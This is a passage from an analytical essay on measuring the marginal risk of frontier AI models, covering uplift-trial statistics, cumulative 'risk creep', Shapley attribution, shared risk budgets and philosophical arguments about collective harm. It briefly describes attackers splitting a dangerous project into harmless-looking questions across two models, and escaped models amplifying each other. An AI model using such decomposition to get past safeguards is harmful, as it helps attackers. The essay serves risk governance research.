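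The trial by Hong and colleagues is a real example. They report differences and ratios for all five tasks, which together give the success rates below.

| Task | Internet only | With language models | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 | 0.85 |
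| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 | 1.58 |

The models helped most with growing cells if the gain is measured as a difference, but most with measuring RNA if it is measured as a ratio, even though the difference for RNA was less than a third as large. None of the differences is statistically significant, so the table doesn't establish which task benefited most, but it shows that choosing between a difference and a ratio can reverse the order.

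A single result can also change the ratio substantially when few people in the control arm succeed. Five students in that arm measured the RNA. If one of them had failed, the difference would have risen from 3.8 to 5.1 percentage points and the ratio from 1.58 to 1.97, which could have been reported as a doubling of the success rate.

Multiplying the ratios for separate steps can also mislead. The ratios for the trial's three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) multiply to about 1.6, but the measured ratio for the whole sequence was 0.79. The first figure would mean that the models made the whole sequence 60% more likely to succeed. Much of the gap may be chance, because there were only nine successes in total. But multiplication also assumes that success at one step makes no difference to success at the next, and here it clearly did. If the steps had been independent,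 about 1.2% of the control arm would have completed all three, instead of 6.6%.

A ratio used as a threshold can also be impossible to reach. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the control arm's success rate. For growing cells, the ratio would have been at most 1.81 even if everyone with a language model had succeeded, so no result could have met a twofold threshold. Under a post-AI baseline, the control arm improves with each new generation of models, so a fixed ratio becomes harder to reach and eventually impossible, even though more people are able to do harm than before.

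Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to identify "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparison with appropriate base cases. The arithmetic above suggests that developers should also decide in advance whether to measure the increase as a ratio or a difference. Otherwise the same increase from 1% to 6% could count as substantial because it is sixfold, or as minimal because it is only five percentage points.

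*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating an increase in risk as an absolute difference, in percentage points or deaths. It gives the example that heart attacks kill far more people than shark attacks, so a 5% rise in deaths from each would cause many more additional deaths from heart attacks. An increase stated in absolute terms is still a marginal risk, because it depends on a baseline, and shouldn't be confused with a model's absolute risk.

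The absolute increase seems like the right measure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, since people are harmed by the additional attacks. The ratio can still be useful for prediction. The students in a trial may succeed 20% of the time without AI, while the people who might attempt an attack succeed 1% of the time. If a model multiplies both groups' success rates by 1.25, it adds 5 points for the students and only 0.25 points for the attackers. If it instead adds 5 points for everyone, it makes the attackers six times as successful. The second assumption predicts 20 times as much additional harm as the first, and readers can't tell from a single trial with students which is correct. If a report gives the success rates with and without AI, readers can try either assumption.

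### How the format affects readers

The 2011 Cochrane review *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl et al.) combined studies in which health professionals and members of the public saw the same treatment effect presented in different forms. For instance, a drug that lowers the risk of a disease from 2% to 1% can be described as halving the risk or as reducing it by one percentage point. Participants understood the relative and absolute forms about equally well, but they tended to perceive the relative reduction as larger and found it more persuasive. The review also found that people understand frequencies, such as 10 in 1,000, better than percentages.

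These studies mostly concerned benefits to patients, so the size of the effect may be different for rare disasters caused by AI. If the direction is the same, a company that wants to emphasise a model's danger will prefer "58% more novices succeeded at measuring RNA", and a company that wants to play it down will prefer "an increase of 3.8 percentage points". About 66 in 1,000 novices succeeded with only the Internet and about 104 in 1,000 with language models as well, and a reader can work out both figures from these frequencies.

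## How can each model add little while the total risk grows large?

In the invented example with one kind of disaster, a new model raised the yearly probability from 0.29% to 0.37%. The probability without modern AI was 0.10%, so earlier models had already added 0.19 percentage points. Suppose there were four earlier models, and all five developers could release a model only if it added less than 0.10 points to the risk in a world with the best models already available.

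| Model | Yearly risk after release | Points added | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | – | – |
| Model 1 | 0.13% | 0.03 | 1.30 |
| Model 2 | 0.17% | 0.04 | 1.31 |
| Model 3 | 0.22% | 0.05 | 1.29 |
| Model 4 | 0.29% | 0.07 | 1.32 |
| Model 5 | 0.37% | 0.08 | 1.28 |

Everyone applies the rule correctly and every model passes, yet the risk rises by 0.27 points, to 3.7 times its starting level.

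### Why a limit on each step doesn't limit the sum

Let *r*₀ be the risk before the first model and *r*₁ to *r*ₙ the risk after each release. Then

(*r*₁ − *r*₀) + (*r*₂ − *r*₁) + … + (*r*ₙ − *r*ₙ₋₁) = *r*ₙ − *r*₀

Each level between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. For the five models, 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.37 − 0.10 = 0.27.

The rule limits each bracket on the left. If the limit is *c*, *n* releases can raise the risk by almost *n* × *c*, and the rule puts no limit on *n*. With a limit of 0.10 percentage points per release, ten releases could take the risk from 0.10% to almost 1.10%. Ten developers who each release one model a year could do this in one year. If the limit were halved, the same increase could still happen in two years.

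A developer can also stay within the rule by splitting a release into smaller steps. If a sixth model multiplied the risk by 1.3 again, the risk would rise from 0.37% to 0.48%, and this 0.11-point increase would break the rule. The developer could instead release a weaker version first, raising the risk to 0.42%, and the full version a few months later. The two releases would add 0.05 and 0.06 points, so both would pass. A company may prefer frequent small updates for commercial reasons, without intending to get around the rule.

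A limit on the ratio would be even weaker in the long run, because the increase it allows would grow with the risk. Each of the five models multiplies the risk by about 1.3, so all of them would pass a rule that allowed factors up to 1.35. After ten releases at a factor of 1.3, the yearly risk would be about 1.4%, and after twenty it would be about 19%.

The same formula holds when some steps are negative, as when a new vaccine or a model that mostly helps defenders lowers the risk. So if each step is limited, the total risk can still grow, but it won't necessarily.

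Errors can accumulate too. If each of the five developers had underestimated its own step by 0.02 points, the reported steps would sum to 0.17 instead of 0.27. A developer that measures only the difference from the current world has no reason to look for earlier errors. Adding up published figures also gives the total increase only if each developer starts from the level the previous release reached. If developers instead compare each model with their own previous one, the figures may overlap or leave gaps.

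### Risk creep and the boiling frog

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that, with a post-AI baseline, each model's added risk may appear safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and mentions it as a drawback of moving baselines, which several of its own member companies use.

Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" dynamic in which several companies each loosen their safeguards a little, and each reasonably judges that its own contribution to the risk is small. The total risk then rises even if no one releases a more capable model, so a rule that applies only to new releases would not cover these changes. Williams and colleagues distinguish this from a sudden fall in standards after one company defects, and they consider the gradual version plausible, especially if no regulator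 or other body monitors the total.

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, are most concerned about open-weight models. A company can undo the risk added by a closed model by switching off access, but an open release is permanent. They accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but they reject making an open release depend on how its marginal risk compares with that of the previous open release, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". They also point out that models without adequate safeguards are already widely available and could cause significant harm. If the baseline includes them, a very dangerous model can look acceptable. They expect that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk as investment and the number of releases increase.

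These groups warn about what a rule permits, but none of them measured a rise in total risk. Nobody has a series of real figures like those in the table. Open-weight models failed completely at simulated network attacks in 2025 and no longer do, but nobody can convert such test results into a number of real attacks.

Ziosi and colleagues list the measurement of accumulated risk as an open problem. They ask how developers who use several measures at once can describe risk in a way that stays comparable and reflects accumulation across the industry. They classify this as an implementation shortcoming rather than a lack of scientific consensus. That seems optimistic, because even someone who knew the exact total would have trouble dividing it among the models responsible.

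### Models available at the same time

In the chain, each model's share is the increase in aggregate risk at the time of its release, so the share depends on when the model was released. A model's leave-one-out contribution is instead the amount by which aggregate risk would fall today if that model were removed and all others stayed.

In the chain, each model can do everything its predecessors could, and attackers can get any of them equally easily. Removing Model 5 would lower the risk from 0.37% to 0.29%, so its contribution is 0.08 percentage points. Removing any one of the other four would change nothing, because attackers would use Model 5. The contributions therefore sum to 0.08 points, although the five models together add 0.27 points. Once a more dangerous Model 6 came out, Model 5's contribution would also fall to zero. Only the developer of the newest model would have a contribution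 above zero, and that contribution would always be within the limit.

The sum can also be too large. In the table below, models A and B together always raise the yearly risk from 0.10% to 0.37%, but how they do so varies.

| Relation between the models | Risk with A or B alone | Risk with both | Leave-one-out contribution of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | 0.37% | 0.37% | 0 | 0 |
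| Separate harms | 0.235% | 0.37% | 0.135 | 0.27 |
| Harmful only in combination | 0.10% | 0.37% | 0.27 | 0.54 |

If the models are interchangeable, either developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would prevent none of the increase in risk. If the models are harmful only in combination, withdrawing either one would prevent the whole increase. By this measure, each developer is then responsible for all 0.27 points, and the two amounts add up to twice the actual increase.

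Each of the three situations is realistic for some kind of harm. Two chatbots that give equally good advice on the same weapon are close to interchangeable. Accidents are more like separate harms. Williams and colleagues note that the risk of bad health advice, or of a chatbot worsening someone's mental illness, probably grows with the number of people exposed, so a second unsafe model harms additional people.

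Raman and colleagues also think that two risky models would probably help an attacker more together than either would alone, because models have different strengths. An attacker might use a weaker model without safeguards to split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, and a stronger model to answer them. They therefore warn that testing models one at a time may understate the risk.

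Leave-one-out contributions can be zero for much larger groups. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Removing any one mine leaves four, which are still enough to cause the cancer, so each mine's contribution is zero even though the mines together caused the disease. Some courts would still hold every mine liable.

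The problem gets worse if developers include models that don't exist yet in their baselines. Suppose neither A nor B is available, and each developer expects the other to release an interchangeable model. Both calculate an addition of 0.37 − 0.37 = 0 and release their models, and the risk rises by 0.27 points. If either had used the actual world as its baseline, it would have calculated an addition of 0.27 and stopped under the 0.10-point rule. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns about this kind of mutual recklessness.

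### Dividing the total with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a standard way to divide a joint result among contributors. Imagine that the models arrive one at a time, and consider every possible order of arrival. For each order, record how much the risk rises when a particular model arrives. The average of these increases is the model's Shapley value:

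φ(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)]

Here *v* is the yearly risk with a given set of models, *P* is the set that arrived before model *i*, and the sum runs over all *n*! orders of the *n* models.

If the two models are interchangeable, A adds 0.27 points when it arrives first and nothing when it arrives after B. Its Shapley value is the average over these two possible orders, (0.27 + 0) / 2 = 0.135. If the models are harmful only in combination, A adds nothing when it arrives first and 0.27 points when it arrives after B, so its Shapley value is again 0.135. B's value is also 0.135 in each case, and the two values sum to 0.27 because Shapley values always sum to the total increase.

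In the chain of five models, all of them can produce the first 0.03 points, so they share that step equally. Four models share the next 0.04, three share the 0.05, two share the 0.07, and Model 5 alone accounts for the last 0.08. Its Shapley value is therefore

0.03/5 + 0.04/4 + 0.05/3 + 0.07/2 + 0.08 ≈ 0.148

By the same method, Model 1's share is 0.006 points. Model 5's share is almost twice the 0.08 points that its developer would report against a post-AI baseline. The larger figure looks more reasonable, since an attacker could use Model 5 to do everything the older models allow.

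But dividing the risk among models in a way that looks fair doesn't show what anyone should do. The Shapley value is 0.135 both for interchangeable models and for models that are harmful only in combination. Withdrawing one model leaves the risk unchanged in the first case but removes the entire increase in the second.

The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. Suppose A's developer releases a second version of its model, interchangeable with both A and B. Each of the three models then gets 0.09 points, so B's share falls by a third even though neither B nor the total risk has changed. Counting companies instead of models would restore the equal split. If the analyst also counts the attacker, without whom neither A nor B does any harm, the attacker gets 0.18 points and each of the two original models gets only 0.045.

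No one could reliably calculate Shapley values for real models. With ten models, the formula requires the risk for 1,024 combinations, including the one with no models, and it is hard to estimate the risk even for the combination that actually exists. Even exact Shapley values wouldn't settle whether a total increase of 0.27 points is acceptable, or whether averaging over hypothetical orders in which the models arrive is a fair way to assign responsibility.

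### When several developers could each cause the same catastrophe

When the risk is high, each of three similar developers can add much less than a third of the total. Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first to build one has a 10% chance of making it safe. A safe system would stop anyone from building a dangerous one later, while an unsafe one would kill everyone.

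| Developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

With two developers, the chance that both fail to build the system is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. That leaves a 96% chance that at least one succeeds, and 90% of 96% is 86.4%. A third developer makes a difference only in the 4% of cases where the other two fail, so it adds 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 2.88 percentage points.

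The catastrophe is overdetermined, meaning that several developers could usually each have caused it alone. The three leave-one-out contributions therefore sum to only 8.64 points of the 89.28-point total. Each developer could say that quitting alone would barely reduce the risk, but if all three quit, the risk from them would disappear.

Overdetermination matters much less when the individual risks are small. Williams and colleagues describe a risky model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and suggest that a second such model could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, so the second model adds almost as much as the first. So a developer who calls its marginal risk negligible because others would cause the catastrophe anyway is assuming that the total risk is already very high.

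Correlation can make the marginal risk small even when the total is low. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's model may well be present in the others. If two models share the same flaw, and there is a 1% chance that it causes a loss of control in both, the total risk is 1% with one model or two, so the second model adds no risk. In the example with three developers, if either all of them can build the powerful system or none can, the chance of catastrophe is 72% however many developers there are.

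Williams and colleagues worry that several escaped models might interact by exchanging code or amplifying each other's harmful behaviour. Two models could then pose more than twice the risk of one.

These calculations also assume that a new developer doesn't change how the others behave. Suppose a third developer makes everyone hurry, and the chance of making the first system safe falls from 10% to 5%. The chance of catastrophe becomes 0.992 × 0.95 = 94.24%, so the third developer adds 7.84 percentage points instead of 2.88.

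A defender of the third developer could argue that it is more careful than the others. If it had a 50% chance of making its system safe, and all three were equally likely to get there first, the chance of catastrophe would be about 76%. That is ten points lower than without it, so its marginal risk would be negative. This is a reason for a careful company to take part, but only if the company is right about its own abilities and its entry doesn't make the others hurry. Under the same assumptions, the chance that this company's own system would kill everyone would still be about 17%.

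### Rules that might hold the total down

One possible remedy is to limit how fast the risk may grow. If the whole industry could add at most 0.10 percentage points a year, a developer would gain nothing by splitting a release in two, and the number of developers wouldn't matter. The industry would have to share one limit, because ten companies with separate allowances of 0.10 points could add a full point a year. Even a shared limit would allow the risk to grow from 0.10% to 1.10% in ten years. The total would stay steady only if something else, such as better vaccines or more secure software, lowered the risk each year by as much as the industry added.

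According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report, in late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a mandatory waiting period for new models that are significantly more capable. For an initial 60 to 90 days, developers could not use such a model to make future frontier models more capable. The aim is to prevent each AI system from developing the next without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models.

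This proposal limits the pace of AI research. If a developer would otherwise produce a new generation every 60 days, a 14-day pause in each cycle would reduce its output from about six generations a year to five, and a 90-day pause would reduce it to between two and three. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the rule as InfoQ describes it restricts use of the new model but not work with older ones. The pauses would not change the risk after a given number of generations unless developers used the time to improve their safeguards. Giving them time to do so is one of the reasons for the proposal.

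A fixed baseline addresses the total more directly. If the developers in the chain had compared each model with the original 0.10%, Models 1 and 2 would have added 0.03 and 0.07 percentage points, and Model 3 would have added 0.12 and failed. Splitting Model 3 into smaller releases would not have helped it pass.

The total rise is also easier to measure than the individual steps. In the invented trial with novices, a few dozen people were enough to detect the whole rise since 2021, while detecting the last four points took thousands. If the whole rise had come in four-point steps, ordinary trials would probably have missed each one.

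However, a fixed baseline doesn't prevent accumulation if the assessor looks at only one new model at a time. Two models that are harmful only in combination would each add no risk to the world of 2021, and both would pass. Ten models that each add 0.09 points through separate accidents would also pass, although together they would add 0.9. To catch these cases, the assessor has to compare the fixed baseline with a world that contains all current models as well as the new one. But then a harmless new model would fail if the existing models had already used up the permitted increase.

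At that point the fixed baseline becomes a shared budget. Suppose a regulator decides that the yearly risk must never exceed 0.40%. After Model 5, only 0.03 percentage points remain. A sixth model that would raise the risk to 0.48% can't be released, and neither can a weaker version that would raise it to 0.42%. Of the three remedies, only a shared budget limits the total risk regardless of how many models and developers there are.

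Someone would have to decide who may use the risk budget. If it goes to whoever releases first, developers have a reason to hurry. Assigning each model the risk it would add on its own to a world without AI would double-count the risk from interchangeable models. Leave-one-out contributions would assign those models no risk, and Shapley values would change a developer's share whenever a competitor released a model. A regulator could avoid part of this difficulty by checking only whether the next release would take the total over the limit, but it would still need to estimate the total.

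The budget also has to bind every developer, because a budget that only one company observes doesn't limit the total risk. Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk of its own models to acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did. It says it changed this in the current version because the overall risk depends on several developers, which creates a collective action problem. The new policy therefore sets out Anthropic's own plans alongside recommendations for the whole industry, which may be sensible but don't bind other developers.

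Finally, the regulator would need a way to reduce the risk if it had underestimated it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* advises developers to be ready to reduce aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high. Developers of closed models could restrict access or withdraw the model. An open-weight model permanently uses up its share of the risk budget, and that share includes any risk people add later by fine-tuning the model or combining it with newer ones.

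## Does a harm matter less when the total is large or others would cause it anyway?

Suppose each disaster in the example with five models kills a million people. Before the release of Model 5, the expected number of deaths was 2,900 a year. The release adds 800. People also use Model 5 to cause 1,200 of the original 2,900 deaths, which they would otherwise have caused with an older model.

Its developer could play down these deaths by saying that 800 is few compared with 2,900, or that the other 1,200 would have happened anyway. The comparison with a large background total is a poor argument. The argument that others would have caused the deaths anyway is better, and it has troubled philosophers for decades because it is sometimes correct.

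### A small part of a large total

A harm's absolute significance is how much it matters given its own size, and its relative significance is how much it matters compared with a background or an alternative. If 800 people die, their deaths have the same absolute significance whether 2,900 or three million others die that year, but their relative significance is much smaller in the worse year. This distinction differs from the one between absolute and marginal risk, because a marginal risk has both kinds of significance. Model 5's marginal risk is 800 deaths in absolute terms and about 22% of the new total in relative terms.

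Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, draws a similar distinction between "value" and "significance" while asking whether the vastness of the universe makes human life unimportant. A pain is equally bad in a tiny universe and an infinite one, so its value stays the same. Its significance is how much attention it deserves, which depends on what else is being considered. An accident that fills pages of the Didcot Gazette may get only a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire.

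Kahane adds that a large background makes a harm less important only if it contains other things that matter. Someone in agony has to compete for attention in a hall full of other sufferers, but not in a vast empty one. The 2,900 other deaths are like the other sufferers, while the eight billion people who survive the year are more like the empty hall. A developer therefore can't make 800 deaths less important by describing them as one ten-millionth of the world's population.

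Relative significance is a sensible guide when time is limited. A regulator with ten inspectors should send them where they can prevent the most harm. But if an eleventh inspector could prevent the 800 deaths and could do nothing about the other 2,900, she should still prevent the 800.

People don't reliably distinguish the two kinds of significance. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people valued saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives were at risk. In one experiment, 162 students read about Rwandan refugees dying of a disease spread by dirty water. A small country could send a plane with water-purifying equipment, which would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. Some camps held 11,000 refugees and others held 250,000.

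The students chose to send the plane to the small camps 93% of the time, but to the large camps only 59%. These figures exclude students who believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp. A reasonable fear of riots over scarce water in a crowded camp is also unlikely to explain the gap, because the remaining students favored the small camps just as much when other countries were already supplying 93% of the water.

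In another experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked students how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About two thirds set a higher number for diseases that killed more people. In this group, the median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The effect was much weaker when the students saw side by side how many lives each treatment would save. Most then ranked the treatments by that number.

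These experiments were about saving lives, not adding danger. Earlier research on how people perceive war deaths, which Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite, suggests a similar effect for losses. The perceived size of a war grew with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. On that curve, a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 deaths seems about 18 times as large as a rise from 99,000 to 100,000. The distortion almost disappeared when people saw the losses as deaths per day.

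In a further study, 44% of the students said explicitly that it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, although nearly all of them knew that the number of lives saved was the same. An experiment can't show that this way of valuing lives is wrong, but Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, calls it incoherent, because people vigorously protect a life when it is the only one at risk and value it less when many others are in danger. That seems right, since a refugee in the larger camp loses just as much by dying as one in the smaller camp.

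### Why an equal share is the wrong measure

The argument that others would cause the harm anyway needs a different answer. Parfit (1984) discusses it in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. One of the mistakes is to think that each member of a group produces an equal share of what the group achieves.

A hundred miners are trapped in rising flood water. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all the miners. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. If each rescuer is credited with an equal share of the lives saved, her share for joining the rescue is 100/5 = 20 lives, which is more than ten, so she should join. But the other four could save all the miners without her, so if she joins, the ten people die needlessly.

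The equal share can also be too small. Suppose four people are all needed to save a hundred miners, no one else is available, and one of the four could instead save fifty people elsewhere. His share of the rescue would be 25 lives, so if he goes by his share, he leaves to save the fifty and the hundred miners drown.

Parfit concludes that people should compare what happens if they act with what happens if they don't. By that comparison, each of the four people in the second rescue counts as saving all hundred miners, so their individual contributions add up to 400 lives saved when there are only 100 miners. He doesn't regard this as an objection, because each of them saves the hundred with the help of the others. Leave-one-out contributions also often fail to sum to the total risk, but this is not a flaw if the aim is to decide what to do.

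### Acts that are harmful together

Parfit's reasoning so far supports the use of marginal risk, but his next case does not. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If only the difference made by each act counted, neither shooter would have done anything wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. He answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

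Without a limit, this principle would imply that bystanders acted wrongly. The man would also have lived if the two killers and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which includes the two killers but not Astaire. Likewise, if two companies release interchangeable dangerous models, the group includes both companies but not a third whose model is harmless.

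In another version, one person tricks the victim into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and a second person kills him painlessly before it works. Parfit holds that both act wrongly, even though the victim was already dying when the second person killed him. He thinks the second person would not act wrongly if the killing were only an unavoidable side effect of saving someone else's life, and if the second person did it only because the victim was about to die anyway. In that case the victim would lose nothing and another person would survive.

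A company that releases a dangerous model after a rival has done so could use this defence only if it met similar conditions. It would have to show that it released the model only because the rival's was already available, that its release did no further harm to anyone, and that the release gave people a benefit they would otherwise have lacked.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, points out a problem with appealing to groups. Even if a group ought to act differently, each member controls only their own behaviour. Suppose one of the two shooters knows that the other will fire whatever happens, and that a hostage elsewhere will die unless both shooters fire. The man dies in either case, so refusing to fire saves nobody and lets the hostage die. Kagan doesn't claim that this kind of conflict can't be resolved, but he finds it unclear how much weight a group's duty should have for one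 of its members.

### Small effects and small chances

In a 1975 article called "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. On the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. The bandits then begin to have moral doubts, so on the next raid each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean. All the bowls are empty again, but each bandit leaves with a clear conscience.

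Parfit has a harsher version, in which each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but after a thousand presses they are all in severe pain. If one press adds one unit of pain per victim, each torturer adds 1,000 units, as much as if he had inflicted them all on one person. People who deny that a pain can be imperceptible can still condemn the torturers for what they do together.

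Parfit then supposes that only one torturer comes to work, on a morning when the victims are already in considerable pain from natural causes. The torturer presses his button once. Parfit is inclined to think this is wrong too, but he knows many people who disagree.

Their disagreement matters for the choice of baseline. In the example with five models, 0.10 percentage points of the yearly risk would exist without modern AI, like the pain from natural causes. The developers together add the other 0.27 points. Even someone who would excuse the lone torturer has no reason to treat the risk the other developers added as if it, too, had natural causes.

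Small chances of harm deserve the same attention as small effects when they are repeated often enough. Parfit gives the example of nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. Suppose a reactor has 1,000 parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe. If 100 such reactors run for ten days, that chance is repeated a million times, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

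### Does one act really make no difference?

Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. For a consequentialist, an act that changes nothing can't be wrong, so Kagan tries to show that the acts in question do change something, at least on average.

His main example is a shopper who buys a factory-farmed chicken. The shop doesn't adjust its order after every sale. But suppose that every *T*th purchase triggers an order for another *T* chickens. A shopper who doesn't know how many others have bought one has a 1 in *T* chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect is

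(1/*T*) × *T* = 1 chicken

The value of *T* doesn't change the expected effect of one act, because a rarer trigger has a proportionately larger effect. If the reasoning is sound, the expected effect of one act equals the average effect of all such acts, so the number of other people acting the same way doesn't excuse anyone.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people often know too much for this to work. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. One more purchase increases the expected number of T-shirts by one only if it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking sales past 18,000, and the real chance is far smaller. If monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of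 500, a purchase increases the expected number by less than one ten-millionth of a T-shirt.

The expected effect of one purchase can also be larger than the average. If Richard expects to sell between 17,500 and 18,500 T-shirts and every number in that range is equally likely, one purchase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering 5,000 more, so its expected effect is five more T-shirts. The average is a good estimate only for someone who has no idea where the threshold is.

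Likewise, a developer whose AI model is interchangeable with many others can know that it adds almost no risk. But if nobody knows how much help would bring the weapon within an attacker's reach, a small improvement has a small chance of making a very large difference. Kagan's argument therefore gives developers a good reason not to round a small marginal risk down to zero, but it doesn't justify assigning them an average share of the total when their marginal risk really is close to zero.

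Budolfson also notes an awkward consequence of looking only at the difference an act makes. Factory farmers could deliberately breed and waste so many extra animals that no single purchase would ever affect production. By causing more suffering, they would make buying their chickens unobjectionable. Similarly, careless developers could raise the level of risk in a post-AI baseline, which would make the risk added by a new model look more acceptable.

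A different response is that someone can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. Nefsky (2016) argues this in *Featured Philosop-her*, where she discusses people's moral reasons in situations of "collective impact", in which the result depends on how many people act in a certain way. If a candidate wins by a million votes, it is natural to say that each of her voters helped to elect her, even though she would have won without that person's vote.

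### If I don't do it, someone else will

Glover's title also fits an excuse that doesn't depend on the effect being small. A scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons and says that another scientist would otherwise have taken it. The harm from the weapons is large, but it would probably occur without him.

This reasoning is sometimes sound. Parfit describes a person who can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. She knows that somebody else will certainly save the life but that nobody else can save the arm. She should save the arm. Few people would object, although she relies on the same premise as the scientist, that someone else will do the job if she doesn't.

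The harm the scientist adds by accepting the job depends on who would otherwise take it. If there is a 90% chance that an equally able person would take the job, and the weapons would kill 1,000 people, his acceptance adds an expected 100 deaths. If he is more talented than his replacement, he adds more. He could reduce expected deaths by taking the job and deliberately doing it badly, but employers usually notice bad work.

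Courts have struggled with the same excuse. They usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. This test fails when two people each start a fire, the fires merge, and either alone would have burned down the house, because each arsonist can show that the house would have burned anyway.

The American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test in the 1980s. Under it, an act is a cause of a harm if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Exposure at any two of the five asbestos mines was enough to cause the worker's cancer, so any two mines form a sufficient set. Exposure at only one would not have been enough, so both mines in each pair are necessary to it. All five mines are therefore causes.

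Under this test, Model 5 is a cause of the 1,200 deaths that people would otherwise have brought about with older models, provided that its help was necessary to the plans they actually carried out. An unused older model was not a cause of those deaths, even though it would have worked just as well. Absolute risk measures something close to causation in this sense.

English courts faced a related problem with asbestos, where the facts were uncertain. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Doctors couldn't tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords decided that an employer could be held liable for materially increasing the risk. In 2006 it limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but Parliament soon reversed this for mesothelioma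 and let victims recover the full amount from any one of the employers.

Equal or proportionate shares are a reasonable way to divide a bill, even though they were a bad guide for the rescuers at the mine. The courts were deciding who should pay for harm that had already happened. Their decision doesn't show how many workers would have stayed healthy if one employer had supplied masks.

### The two careless laboratories

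Critics of marginal risk in AI policy compare an AI developer to the director of a virus laboratory whose security is so bad that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is equally careless wouldn't make it acceptable for her to carry on, so it is hard to see why a similar discovery should reassure the developer. The critics grant that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but not for putting everyone's lives at risk.

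The verdict on the director is right, but a calculation of marginal risk supports it. If the laboratories have accidents independently, one laboratory operating alone has about an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and with both operating, the chance that at least one does so is about 21.4%. The second laboratory therefore adds 10 percentage points, nearly as much as the first. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline convincing a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. Marginal risk supports that verdict too, because the airline's crashes would add to the competitor's.

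The objection applies only if the second laboratory adds no risk. Suppose both laboratories keep the same virus in an unlocked freezer, and there is a 5% chance each year that a thief will look for it. If the thief finds one freezer locked, he goes to the other laboratory. The annual risk of theft is 5% whether one freezer is unlocked or both are, so each director can say that her own carelessness makes no difference.

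Williams and colleagues report that biosecurity researchers occasionally reason this way. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the risk added by one more may seem low, whereas a new pathogen brings new dangers. This reasoning applies better to theft than to accidents, because every laboratory with poor containment is another place the virus can leak from. Williams and colleagues also point out that this research is under strict regulatory oversight, which frontier AI lacks.

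The best reply to the objection is that a choice can change only what depends on it. If one director buys a lock, the thief goes to the other freezer and the same people die. She could instead spend the money on a vaccine that saves ten people. Buying the lock, like joining the platform as the fifth rescuer, would save no one.

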